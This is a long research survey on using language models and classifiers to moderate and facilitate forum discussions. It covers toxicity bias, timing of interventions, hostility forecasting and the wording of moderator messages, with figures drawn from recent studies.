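People often judge a reply less harshly when they can see the comment it answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared two sets of human labels for about 9,900 replies on news sites. Raters who saw only the replies called 7.2% of them toxic, while raters who also saw the parent comments called 1.2% toxic. The labels came from separate rounds, so context may not explain the whole difference.

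Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model, did not benefit in the same way. It tends to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. For example, it flagged "You're lecturing a fence post" but not "They're lecturing a fence post." Among comments that human raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or its variants and 51% of those with four or more uses. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%.

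Replies deep in a thread contain "you" more often, so Haiku flagged too many of them. Adding the parent comment increased this bias by about a quarter, even though it could have helped by showing the model that "you" was just part of answering someone. Rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only 25% of the bias, so the model was also reacting to something else in the exchange. A forum that adds the parent comment to protect people in long arguments could flag them more as a result.

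Results from earlier systems were also mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites three studies in which article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points, and others in which general background information made no difference or made detection worse.

The labels can also make useful context appear to reduce a model's accuracy. If annotators labeled a reply as a violation without seeing the parent comment, a model that uses the parent to correctly judge the reply acceptable will be scored as wrong.

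### Speech about groups

Commercial moderation services often receive a post without context and have to judge it mostly by its vocabulary. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries in 2024 to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and to Perspective API. One test set, ToxiGen, contains partly machine-written statements, many of which demean a group without using slurs. Perspective API missed 75% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. On HateXplain, where the posts are blunter, it missed 21% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 42% of the others.

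Lack of context doesn't explain all of this. Perspective API ranked ToxiGen's statements fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful ones. The services also relied heavily on the names of groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, only half of which were hateful. When Hartmann and colleagues changed only the group named in a sentence, terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service.

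They also read a sample of the mistakes. Counterspeech made up 6–9% of the wrongly flagged posts, depending on the service, and reclaimed slurs made up to 10%. Among the hateful posts that the services missed, 19–28% were implicit. By relying on vocabulary, a service can therefore both silence a group's members and fail to protect them.

Recognizing some coded hate requires knowledge from outside the thread. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a submission by a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes a video celebrating the Holocaust that used a juice-box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A forum can add this meaning to its rules, but the model must then avoid flagging ordinary uses of the emoji, such as in posts about packed lunches.

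Extra guidance has had mixed results in helping models recognize reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models, including older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 300 posts. Members of the communities the slurs target had labelled each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. The models' agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding definitions of the two uses helped GPT-4o but made Llama 3 worse.

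ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved most when its policy allowed reclaimed language. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation also fell for derogatory uses, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. A forum that made this change would probably miss more real abuse.

The members themselves often disagreed with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of only 0.06 to 0.21, on a similar scale, among the members who labelled each slur. Asking them to assume that the author belonged to their community barely raised agreement on whether to report a post, so a model can't satisfy all of them even when it is given the author's profile.

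Dialect is another case where context helps people more reliably than models. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that an older trained classifier scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as standard American English. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe a 2019 experiment in which people were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. Dialect cues can also change a model's decision. Leaving out the author's profile doesn't remove these cues, because they are in the wording. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that text resembling African American English is flagged more often even when nothing states the author's race.

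In other languages, the model may misinterpret the context it receives. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful sentences and harmless ones that resembled them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, which widened the gap between languages.

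### Harm in counselling conversations

Even a complete conversation may not be enough. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three moderation systems on 258 counselling transcripts and compared the results with human labels. They reported recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful cases flagged and the share of harmless cases cleared:

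balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2.

Random guessing scores 0.5. For example, a system that flags 30% of cases at random will flag about 30% of the harmful ones and clear about 70% of the harmless ones, which averages to 0.5. Flagging at any other random rate, or flagging nothing, gives the same score. The formula also gives the false-positive rates, which Kim and colleagues did not list.

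| System | Recall | Implied false-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 9% | 3% | 0.53 |
| ShieldGemma | 3% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 33% | 0.51 |
| Mistral model trained on counselling data | 51% | 35% | 0.58 |

ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing, while Llama Guard flagged about a third of both harmful and harmless cases. Around 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from a category that treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. That rule may be sensible for a chatbot, but advice is a normal part of counselling, so the policy did not suit the setting even though the model had the full thread.

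Kim and colleagues tried giving systems one another's definitions, but the results were not useful. Even the specially trained model missed about half the harm. The study is therefore a reason not to use these off-the-shelf filters on a support forum. It did not test a general model prompted with rules written for counselling, so how well such a model would do there remains an open question.

### Testing one piece at a time

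To find out whether a piece of context helps, the forum's owner can run the model on the same posts with and without it. The test needs several hundred real posts, including many that moderators left up. Reviewers should label each post after seeing everything the model might be given.

The rest of the prompt should stay the same when context is added or removed. For example, the prompt in *ModelCitizens* (2025) always includes a context field, which contains "NA" when there is no context. After measuring how many verdicts change by chance, the owner adds each piece of context separately. Starting with all the context and removing one piece at a time is also useful, because some pieces overlap.

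Suppose the test set has 200 violations and 800 acceptable posts, with these hypothetical results:

| The model receives | Violations missed | Acceptable posts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post and rules | 60 | 40 | 0.825 |
| Plus parent | 50 | 32 | 0.855 |
| Plus whole thread | 40 | 72 | 0.855 |
| Plus parent and author history | 50 | 33 | 0.854 |

Including the parent comment is worthwhile because it reduces both kinds of error. Including the whole thread gives the same balanced accuracy as the parent alone, but it catches ten more violations and makes 40 more false accusations. If 2% of the forum's comments break the rules, precision would be about 28% with the parent and 15% with the whole thread. The owner should check whether lowering the threshold in the parent-only version would catch the same ten violations with fewer added false accusations. Author history changes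 almost nothing here, so there is no reason to collect it.

A useful control is to attach a parent comment from an unrelated thread. If the model then flags more posts, it is reacting to the extra text or its tone rather than to what the reply means.

The owner should also count false positives and false negatives separately for each language and dialect on the forum. Sabadin and colleagues found that if a report covers only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A model that handles Arabic poorly may wrongly flag very few Arabic posts because it flags so few of them at all, even abusive ones.

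## Deciding when to step into a discussion

A facilitator who has read a whole discussion still has to decide whether to speak now, later or not at all. If she waits until one participant has called another an idiot and friends have joined in, people who came with practical questions may already have left. If she asks everyone to stay calm before anyone has been insulted, she will irritate people who were already calm. Korre and colleagues cite evidence that needless interventions can make a discussion more toxic. They add that experienced facilitators are not confident that they can spot the signs that a conversation is about to escalate.

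### What counts as a needed intervention

Researchers have used three definitions, according to *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*. One places the intervention at the point where the discussion would otherwise turn hostile. Another places it wherever a professional facilitator would have spoken, and the last only where observers agree that somebody should. They give different answers for the same thread:

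| Moment in the thread | Before escalation | Where a professional would speak | Where observers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth says the lane will finish her business | No | Probably, to ask what she needs | Probably not |
| Daniel says nobody will miss the shop | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Ruth calls Daniel an idiot | Too late | Yes | Yes |
| The woman who asked about vans goes quiet | No | Yes, to invite her back | Only if they notice |

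The escalation definition appeals to researchers because labels are easy to collect wherever a platform records the outcome, for instance when a moderator removes a comment. But platforms seldom give a clear signal that a discussion has escalated, and the definition misses successful interventions. If the facilitator calms Daniel, so that Ruth never insults him, the thread is labeled as one that needed no help. The professional definition counts too much, because it includes everything a facilitator says, even "Thank you, Joe" after someone introduces himself. Relying on observers avoids both problems, but observers often disagree.

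The researchers combined the existing collections of discussions into one dataset, PEFKI, with about 18 million comments. Nearly all of them come from a Wikipedia archive that does not identify facilitators. Five smaller collections identify facilitators well enough to test the professional definition. About 93% of the 107,000 comments in these five are transcribed speech from debates, broadcasts and story-sharing sessions, so very little of this evidence comes from anything like a town forum.

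### Cautious experts and eager models

The researchers cut discussions into excerpts of six comments for a survey that used the observers' definition. Ten experts completed the survey, and 721 of the 1,224 excerpts remained after the experts flagged the garbled ones. The published selection criteria for the experts mention degrees in fields such as language technology and experience labelling text, but not experience running discussions. The experts kept confusing facilitation with content moderation, so the researchers trained them in facilitation tactics, but gave them no advice on when to step in.

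Each expert used a 1-to-5 scale to rate whether an excerpt called for encouraging good behaviour, discouraging bad behaviour or doing neither. Six open models did the same: two sizes each of OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, plus Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Most experts chose to stay out of the large majority of discussions, and they were surest of their judgement when they did. Three were more active. Some disagreements arose because the experts focused on different comments. In a thread about political correctness and the First World War, some wanted to reward the polite opening, while others wanted to curb the aggression that followed.

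The models chose to step in much more often than the experts did, mostly to offer praise in neutral discussions. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the majority of the models. In those cases, 52% of the models' labels were for encouragement and 6% for staying out, compared with 5% and 61% of the experts' labels. Many of these excerpts contained little more than greetings, someone managing turns or a long anecdote.

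Besides stepping in too eagerly, a model could choose the wrong kind of intervention. In the 36 cases, 30% of the experts' labels called for discouraging bad behaviour. In one argument about childcare, a user described pregnancy in crude terms aimed at the other person. All ten experts and both Llama models chose to discourage this. Three of the other four models chose to encourage the discussion, and the fourth chose to do both. Praising that exchange would do more harm than saying nothing.

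These are the worst disagreements, about 5% of the excerpts, so they do not show how often a model would make an embarrassing mistake on a forum. The experts' guidelines also included a warning, missing from the models' main prompt, that too many interventions put people off. The researchers tried five other prompts on a fifth of the data. Agreement between a model's decisions under a cautious prompt and under one asking for a "proactive" facilitator ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 depending on the model, where 1 is perfect. The wording clearly matters, but it probably does not explain the whole gap between models and experts.

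### Predicting when a facilitator spoke

The researchers then switched to the professional definition. They gave the same models a comment and up to three earlier ones, and asked them to answer 1 if they would intervene and 0 if not. The correct answer was 1 if a facilitator had made the next comment. For comparison, they trained a ModernBERT classifier on part of the data.

This time, not all the models intervened often. OLMo 2 7B intervened almost every time in all five collections, but outside the Wikipedia disputes, Qwen 2.5 32B intervened at only 2–6% of the moments when a facilitator spoke. The rate also depended on the type of discussion. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3 70B intervened at about 64% of the moments tested in Wikipedia disputes but only about 6% in the story-sharing sessions.

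The two results can both be right because the tasks were different. In the survey, models rated encouragement and discouragement separately, and the prompt listed politeness and helpful explanations as possible reasons to encourage someone, so a model could find something to praise in almost any excerpt. In the prediction task, models had to make a single decision about one moment and saw less of the conversation. It is fair to call these models "over-eager" in the survey, but this isn't a fixed trait, so an owner can't correct it with the same instruction everywhere.

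The Wikipedia disputes are the closest of the five collections to the cycle-lane thread. For every 100 moments when a facilitator spoke, the published precision and recall work out as follows:

| System | Caught | Missed | Interventions added elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 72 | 28 | 104 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43 | 57 | 136 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 96 | 4 | 179 |

With a recall of 0.717, the classifier catches about 72 of every 100 moments that call for intervention. Its precision is 0.407, so those 72 make up 40.7% of its interventions. It therefore intervenes about 176 times in total, including about 104 times at other moments. The same calculation for Llama uses a recall of 0.433 and a precision of 0.241.

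The classifier did better than Llama on both counts, but neither did well. A facilitator spoke next at about 36% of the moments in the models' test, so picking moments at random would give a precision of about 0.36. Llama's precision was lower than that, and the classifier's was only a little higher. Raising the classifier's threshold would not help much, because as the threshold rose, recall fell quickly and precision hardly changed.

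The researchers conclude that classifiers are more reliable than off-the-shelf language models. The classifier was more consistent, in that it never intervened constantly or stayed almost silent. They also claim that it had the best F1 for predicting interventions in every collection, but that is true only after excluding the models that did either. OLMo 2 7B, one of the excluded models, had a higher F1 than the classifier in four of the five collections. Someone who chose a facilitator by F1 alone could therefore end up with one that intervenes constantly.

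Intervening where the real facilitator didn't is not always a mistake. The facilitator may have been busy, or a message one comment earlier might have worked just as well. In this test, a model that intervenes one comment early gets two errors, one for intervening when the facilitator didn't and one for not intervening when the facilitator did.

The Wikipedia labels are especially doubtful because that collection does not identify facilitators. The researchers inferred facilitation from five kinds of comment: asking questions, coordinating edits, clarifying, suggesting a compromise and adding context. Someone arguing for one side could have written any of these. Such comments may also be more common when a dispute is going fairly well, so Llama's low precision could partly reflect a tendency to step in when nobody was cooperating. The published scores do not show whether it did, but a forum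 owner might welcome some of those 136 additions.

The study has other limits. Working facilitators often know the participants and their history, which a short excerpt leaves out. The researchers tested compressed versions of models from 2024 and early 2025. Most importantly, the survey had no agreed right answer, so a model that differs from the experts is not necessarily worse at improving a discussion.

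### Newer models often speak too soon

More recently, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people in conversations when they would have wanted to hear from an AI system. In their study, *When Should AI Chime In?*, 89 people discussed research or planned trips and events in groups of two to four. Afterwards, participants wrote factual messages that would have helped, such as a list of cheap seafood restaurants. Each group then marked the best turn for each message and the range of turns in which it would have been acceptable.

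All participants agreed on the best turn for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. A test that accepts only one exact moment, like the Wikipedia one, will therefore rate a facilitator lower than the participants would.

Fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, read the conversations one turn at a time and decided when to post each message. They posted 46.4% of messages before anyone in the group would have wanted them, and only 1.0% too late for everyone. When the models could see the whole conversation first, 92.7% of their choices were acceptable to at least one participant, so they could pick a suitable moment in hindsight but often did not wait for it.

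Outsiders who did the same task live were too early 39.7% of the time, so part of the problem is that nobody can predict how a conversation will develop. But the models rarely seemed to consider waiting. In the reasoning that the researchers could inspect, 92.8% of the justifications for speaking were only that the message was relevant, and 0.14% involved weighing a later moment. Wang and colleagues did not test asking a model whether the next few comments might offer a better opening, but this would be easy to try.

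The messages in this experiment offered useful facts rather than trying to calm anyone, and participants rarely thought a message should never appear. The experiment therefore tested when to speak much more than whether to speak. Ruth might mind an early note about loading bays less than an early request to be civil.

Tests that involve conflict have mostly used artificial conversations. *CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six older models simulated disputes between people from different cultures and asked at which turn a mediator should step in. The models were right 11–36% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, and tended to choose a turn by its position instead of its content. Training on similar dialogues raised accuracy above 91%, but the models may have learned to recognise the cue that a program used to start each conflict.

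A mediator that speaks promptly does not necessarily help. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight mediators, most of them recent models, on simulated disputes. A mediator's timing score dropped by ten points for each turn it let pass after agreement fell, so one that spoke constantly would score almost perfectly. Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B tied for the highest timing score, 84.6 out of 100, but closed only 20% and 16% of the remaining gap to full agreement. GPT-5.4-mini scored 79.9 and closed 34%.

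The best time to step in also depended on the dispute. Early interventions helped most when the opponents were competitive or quick to anger. Later ones, such as summaries, worked better when the dispute involved three parties or had a long history. The opponents were language models, so this is a hypothesis to test on people, but it is a reason to doubt fixed rules such as "step in after the third angry comment".

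Models can also be too quiet. When language models stood in for people absent from meetings in *Speak for Me* (2026), their main failure was saying nothing. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on synthetic group chats in which silence was usually correct, and the models then missed about half of the occasions when they should have spoken. Further training that weighed missed occasions and interruptions differently reduced the share missed to 19–22%. A developer can evidently make a model more or less talkative, but still has to decide whether missing an occasion to speak is worse than interrupting.

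### Forecasting hostility

If the aim is only to prevent escalation, a forum can use a forecaster, which estimates after each comment how likely the thread is to end in a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 such models on Reddit debates, half of which ended with moderators removing a rude comment. The best, a trained version of Gemma 2 9B, classified about 71% of the threads correctly. It flagged 76% of the hostile threads, on average about four comments before the attack, but also flagged 34% of the civil ones.

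A simple rule for acting on a forecast compares the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of an attack, L the harm that a timely message would prevent and c the harm done by a needless one. Speaking is better than staying silent when

p × L > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + L).

If failing to act is three times as harmful as interrupting needlessly, the facilitator should speak once the probability that intervention is needed exceeds 25%. This assumes that the message would work, and it leaves out the option of reading one more comment before deciding.

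In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read Reddit threads one comment at a time and were asked to raise an alarm before any attack. By their second round, they were about as accurate as the best forecasting model. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of civil threads, compared with 36.2% for the model on the same sample, but caught only 56% of the hostile threads.

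On average, the volunteers acted at lower levels of tension than the forecaster did, as the forecaster measured it, but they held back when tension seemed likely to pass. The forecaster's estimate fell after the next comment in 61% of the cases where it raised an alarm, compared with 24% of the cases where the volunteers acted. This may be because developers train forecasters on threads cut off just before the attack, so the forecasters learn to recognise a tense moment but not a thread that is about to recover.

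Kim and colleagues had a language model write ten possible next replies whenever the forecaster was about to warn that a thread would turn hostile. If more than seven looked calm, the system waited. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% of civil threads with no loss of overall accuracy, but the share of hostile threads caught also fell, from 76% to 68%. Raising the alarm threshold instead of simulating replies gave the same false-alarm rate and caught 67% of hostile threads, though that threshold was chosen using the test answers.

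On a real forum, far fewer than half of all threads turn hostile. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 do, and that the error rates stay the same:

| Forecaster | Hostile threads caught, of 50 | Civil threads flagged, of 950 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 | 326 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B with waiting | 34 | 254 | 12% |
| Volunteers, second round | 28 | 148 | 16% |

Even the volunteers' alarms would be wrong about five times out of six. A facilitator that posted a calming message at every alarm would mostly be addressing people who did not need one. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier trial of such a tool in which 62% of users reported false alarms as a common problem. A false alarm does much less harm when it goes privately to a human facilitator.

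A small forum also lacks enough hostile threads to train its own forecaster, and one trained elsewhere may rely on the wrong vocabulary. A heated argument about software on GitHub uses different words from a political debate on Reddit. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) describes forecasters that were also trained to recognise what each comment does, such as complaining, criticising or agreeing. "Yeah, you're right", for example, can be sarcastic disagreement. This extra training improved forecasts on Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub, especially when training examples were scarce or came from another site.

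Yuan and colleagues also point out that the usual scoring method counts a thread as flagged if any single forecast crosses the threshold, even if the estimate drops right afterwards. They also scored the average forecast over the thread, which favors early and steady warnings. The owner of the cycle-lane forum could run an existing forecaster over old threads, comment by comment, and count how often it would have interrupted a conversation that recovered without help.

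## Writing the message to the participants

A facilitator who has decided to step in still has to choose whom to address and what to say. In the cycle-lane thread, she could write privately to Ruth about the word "idiot". Ruth would then have less reason to defend herself in front of Daniel's friends, but everyone else would see the insult go unanswered. A public message shows the whole forum what the rule means, but it embarrasses Ruth. A private exchange also makes it easier for a model to side with the person it is talking to.

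The content of the message involves similar trade-offs. If the facilitator hides Ruth's comment, the message should cite the rule. A question about deliveries is more useful for restarting the discussion. Sympathy for Ruth's shop may look to Daniel like taking sides. A firm message in the forum's name avoids that, but people may read it as a threat. A message tailored to the quarrel is harder to ignore than a stock one, but it has to describe the quarrel correctly.

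### Two drafts for one quarrel

Suppose Ruth has just called Daniel an idiot and his two friends have joined in against her. A model might draft this public message:

> Thank you all for sharing your thoughts on this important issue. People on both sides feel strongly about it. Let's stay respectful and open-minded, because every viewpoint matters and we can learn from one another.

Or it might draft this one:

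> Calling someone an idiot breaks our rule on personal attacks, and so does saying that nobody will miss their shop. Please leave both out. Ruth, what time do lorries usually stop outside? Someone asked about delivery vans earlier and hasn't had an answer.

The first draft is polite, and a judge that scores courtesy would probably rate it highly. But the draft is so general that it could be posted in a thread on any topic, and Ruth and Daniel can each assume it refers to the other. It also tells the woman who asked about vans to be respectful, though she already was.

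The second draft names the two remarks, applies the same rule to both and asks one person for something she can easily supply. It is also riskier, because if the forum's rule doesn't cover contempt for someone's livelihood, Daniel can fairly object that he didn't break it. The facilitator could send the first two sentences privately to Ruth and Daniel and post only the rest, but then onlookers wouldn't see the correction. Nobody has tested these two drafts, though researchers have tested several of the choices they involve.

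### People who play the offender

Testing an unproven moderator on genuinely angry people could make things worse. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study, used a safer method. It took 20 heated threads from Reddit communities about news, technology and science, and had 28 paid workers play the user whose comment needed moderating. The moderator wrote first, and each side wrote three messages, which nobody on Reddit saw. The workers knew that the moderator might be a bot or a person. Afterwards, they rated from 0 to 4 whether its feedback was specific, whether it was fair, and whether it had made them more cooperative and more respectful.

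Three of the five moderators were GPT-4 with different prompts. The plain prompt specified only a moderator who wanted a more civil environment. Another specified "a wise and loving being" who used nonviolent communication, a method of resolving conflict that replaces blame with observations, feelings, needs and requests. The third, which the researchers call Socratic, used ideas from cognitive behavioural therapy. It instructed the model to acknowledge people's frustrations, give each participant a counterargument and suggest specific ways to make their point better. The other two moderators used Cosmo-XL, a model trained for prosocial conversation.

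| Moderator | Specific | Fair | More cooperative | More respectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 2.58 | 2.86 | 2.36 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4, nonviolent communication | 2.34 | 2.79 | 2.13 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4, Socratic | 3.24 | 3.30 | 2.62 | 2.46 |
| Cosmo-XL | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4, Socratic, rated by observers | 3.48 | 3.14 | 1.89 | 1.78 |

On this scale, 2 means "so-so" and 3 means "somewhat". The Socratic moderator gave specific and fair feedback, but even the people playing the offender reported only a middling effect on their own conduct. Observers who read the same conversations saw a smaller effect. Cho and colleagues suggest that the players felt more influence than their messages showed. The players may also have credited the moderator with a change that never happened. Role play can't settle this, because someone pretending to be angry has no anger to give up. The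 study also had no group that continued without a moderator, so a score of 2.46 does not show that the moderator improved anything.

Socratic questioning may not explain the best scores either. The researchers refined the Socratic prompt more than the others and explicitly requested specific suggestions in it, which was something that one of the four evaluation questions measured. The published extract from a Socratic conversation contains no questions. A forum also couldn't honestly reuse the prompt unchanged, since it instructs the model to write "as a real human reddit user".

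Cosmo-XL's results are another reason not to choose a model for its prosocial training. When a player told it that it sounded racist, it denied this and defended itself, as an ordinary participant would. Human observers gave Cosmo-XL 1.25 for specific feedback, but GPT-4 gave it 2.61 when it judged the same conversations. An owner who relied on GPT-4's scores would have thought a very poor moderator was tolerable.

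### Tailored replies

Like a facilitator's rebuke, counterspeech answers a toxic comment and leaves it up. For *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, answer 128 toxic comments from five political communities on Reddit. They tried 36 versions, which differed in what information the model was given and what extra training it had. Almost 4,800 people rated replies from seven of the versions.

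The versions without extra training did best. When the model could see up to two earlier messages and ten of the author's past comments, raters found its replies more suitable and more likely to persuade the author than replies based on the comment alone. Other raters, who also saw the context, found only the version with just the earlier messages significantly more likely to persuade the author. A forum can therefore probably leave out people's posting histories and lose little. Angry replies seemed less persuasive than others, and cheerful ones also did poorly.

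All these ratings are onlookers' guesses about how someone else would react, and individual raters agreed with one another barely more often than they would by chance. Cima and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which tailored replies increased toxicity while generic warnings reduced hateful posting.

Extra training did clear harm:

| Extra training | What the model saw | Toxic replies | Replies with no moderating act |
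|---|---|---|---|
| None | Comment only | 0% | 0% |
| None | Comment, earlier messages, author's history | 0% | 0% |
| Counterspeech | Comment only | 0.8% | 82.8% |
| Counterspeech and Reddit replies | Comment only | 13.3% | 80.5% |
| Counterspeech and Reddit replies | Comment, earlier messages, author's history | 8.6% | 90.6% |

Out of 128 replies, 13.3% is 17 toxic replies and 0.8% is one. The researchers had added the Reddit replies to make the model sound at home in these communities, and it seems to have picked up their toxicity too. About 19% of the Reddit examples were over the toxicity threshold that the researchers had used to pick comments to answer, compared with 5% of the counterspeech examples. They also considered whether the model was copying the style of the person it was answering, but that fits less well, because the models trained on Reddit replies were toxic more often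 when they could not see that person's history.

A toxicity filter would catch the abusive replies but miss the ones that did no moderating. The researchers checked whether each reply told the user to do something or appealed to a standard of conduct, and many did neither. When a user mocked "red tide" as a political slogan because it brings dead fish to mind, one trained version answered, "I think it's more about the color than anything else." The counterspeech examples had taught the model to rebut claims without addressing the person who made them, and the Reddit examples had taught it to chat. The untrained model received the same information and always produced a recognisable moderating message, so too much information was not the cause.

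This measure works better for rebukes than for facilitation. A question such as "When do deliveries usually come?" would probably count as a failure because it gives no instruction and appeals to no standard. A reply can also pass and still be wrong. After a user wrote that they had forgotten about "that idiot", an untrained version told them not to insult the people of Saskatchewan, apparently misreading the comment.

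Forum owners are better off putting the thread in the prompt than training a model on the forum's own arguments. Such training may do less harm to newer models. The researchers repeated their automatic measurements with the more recent Qwen3-8B, but not the human ratings, and the automatic scores had poorly predicted which versions people preferred.

### The people reading along

Most readers of a public reply are bystanders. *Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 52 young adults in China who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. Each participant read eight hateful posts on a mock-up of the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Each post was followed by a reply from "Civilbot", which was labelled as belonging to the platform. GPT-5 wrote the replies in eight styles, one for each combination of questions or statements, a friendly or a sharp tone, and reasons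 or appeals to emotion.

Participants found the bot fairly credible, at 3.3 out of 5, but rated the strength of its reasons only 2.8. Replies that offered facts or arguments did much better than emotional ones when the tone was friendly, but no better when it was sharp. In interviews, people welcomed questions that seemed genuine and resented rhetorical ones. They found "I stand with" statements hollow from a bot, which one participant called "a void machine". Some were happy to answer hate harshly themselves but uneasy about a machine attacking a person. A bot on the cycle-lane forum would therefore do better to supply the loading hours than to tell Ruth that it stands with small businesses.

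Good replies encouraged some participants to join in but made others feel they no longer needed to, while bad replies discouraged some and provoked others into writing a better answer. On average, confidence and willingness to speak up rose only slightly, and no style of reply did significantly better than the others. The participants were real people, but the posts were staged, and no comparison group saw the same words from a person or saw no reply. Some participants also thought that answering a mild remark could feel like an attack, which is a reason for caution before having a bot rebuke Daniel in public. However, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which public explanations of removals helped onlookers learn what a community accepts.

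### Nonviolent communication with simulated users

Of the three GPT-4 prompts, the one that did worst at making people respectful only named its method, nonviolent communication. In *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) spelled the method out. They told the model to describe observable facts, acknowledge feelings without endorsing blame, ask about missing details before giving advice, and offer options instead of orders.

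The test used only language models. Three small models played users complaining about a conflict and three played the assistant; Llama 3.1 8B played both. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each conversation from −2 for serious escalation to +2 for serious calming. Across 500 conversations per pairing, the new prompt raised the average score for all nine pairings, by 0.08 to 0.22 points.

Changing the simulated user mattered far more. With its ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.02 with the most compliant user and −0.53 with the most stubborn. With the stubborn user, the new prompt cut the share of its conversations that escalated from 64.4% to 56.4%, but most of that drop went to stalemates, and the share that calmed down rose only from 24.4% to 26.6%.

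A small gain is still welcome if it takes only a paragraph of instructions. But each simulated user complained to the assistant alone about somebody who wasn't there, so the study doesn't show how the prompt works when both opponents are reading. Sun and colleagues also told the model that its role was not to judge who was right. An owner who copied that instruction might get a facilitator that won't say Ruth's insult broke a rule.

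### Suggested rewordings

A model can also help people write their own messages, so that no facilitator appears in the thread. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment that paired 1,574 people who disagreed about gun regulation in the United States. In some pairs, GPT-3 helped one person. At every other turn, before that person's message was sent, the model offered three rewordings that kept the content. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their right to their view, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit one or keep the original.

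If Daniel types on the forum that nobody will miss the shop, the model might suggest he write, "I can see the shop matters to you, but I want a safe route to school." He would still be arguing for the lane, and Ruth would have less reason to call him an idiot.

Writers accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners, who received no suggestions, rated the conversations more highly than people in unassisted pairs did. Both members of the assisted pairs became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views, but nobody's position on guns shifted measurably. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence than any of the findings above about messages from a bot. However, the chats were short, private and between strangers, and only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the planned length. Ruth is writing to a neighbour in anger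 and may well ignore the suggestion.

It is also somewhat uncomfortable that a partner feels better understood because of words a machine supplied. The writer did choose to send those words, whereas no person chooses to send a bot's sympathy. But a writer who accepts every suggestion without reading it is hardly listening to their partner.

Later work extends the idea but does not repeat the experiment. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 test of a tool that recommended comments to users on the discussion platform adhocracy+. The tool raised participation and improved users' view of the discussion without making them feel less in control.

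### Statements for the whole group

Near the end of a discussion, a facilitator may try to write a statement that everyone can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this, built at Google DeepMind and named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system then chooses a statement by using the predicted rankings as votes in an election.

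Suppose there are three drafts for the street: keep the parking, build the lane, or build the lane and let lorries stop before nine. The model predicts that Ruth would rank the parking first, the compromise second and the lane alone last, that Daniel would rank them in the reverse order, and that the woman who asked about vans would rank the compromise first. The compromise wins because it beats each of the other drafts by two votes to one. In the experiments, members also ranked real drafts themselves, criticised the winner and voted again on revised versions.

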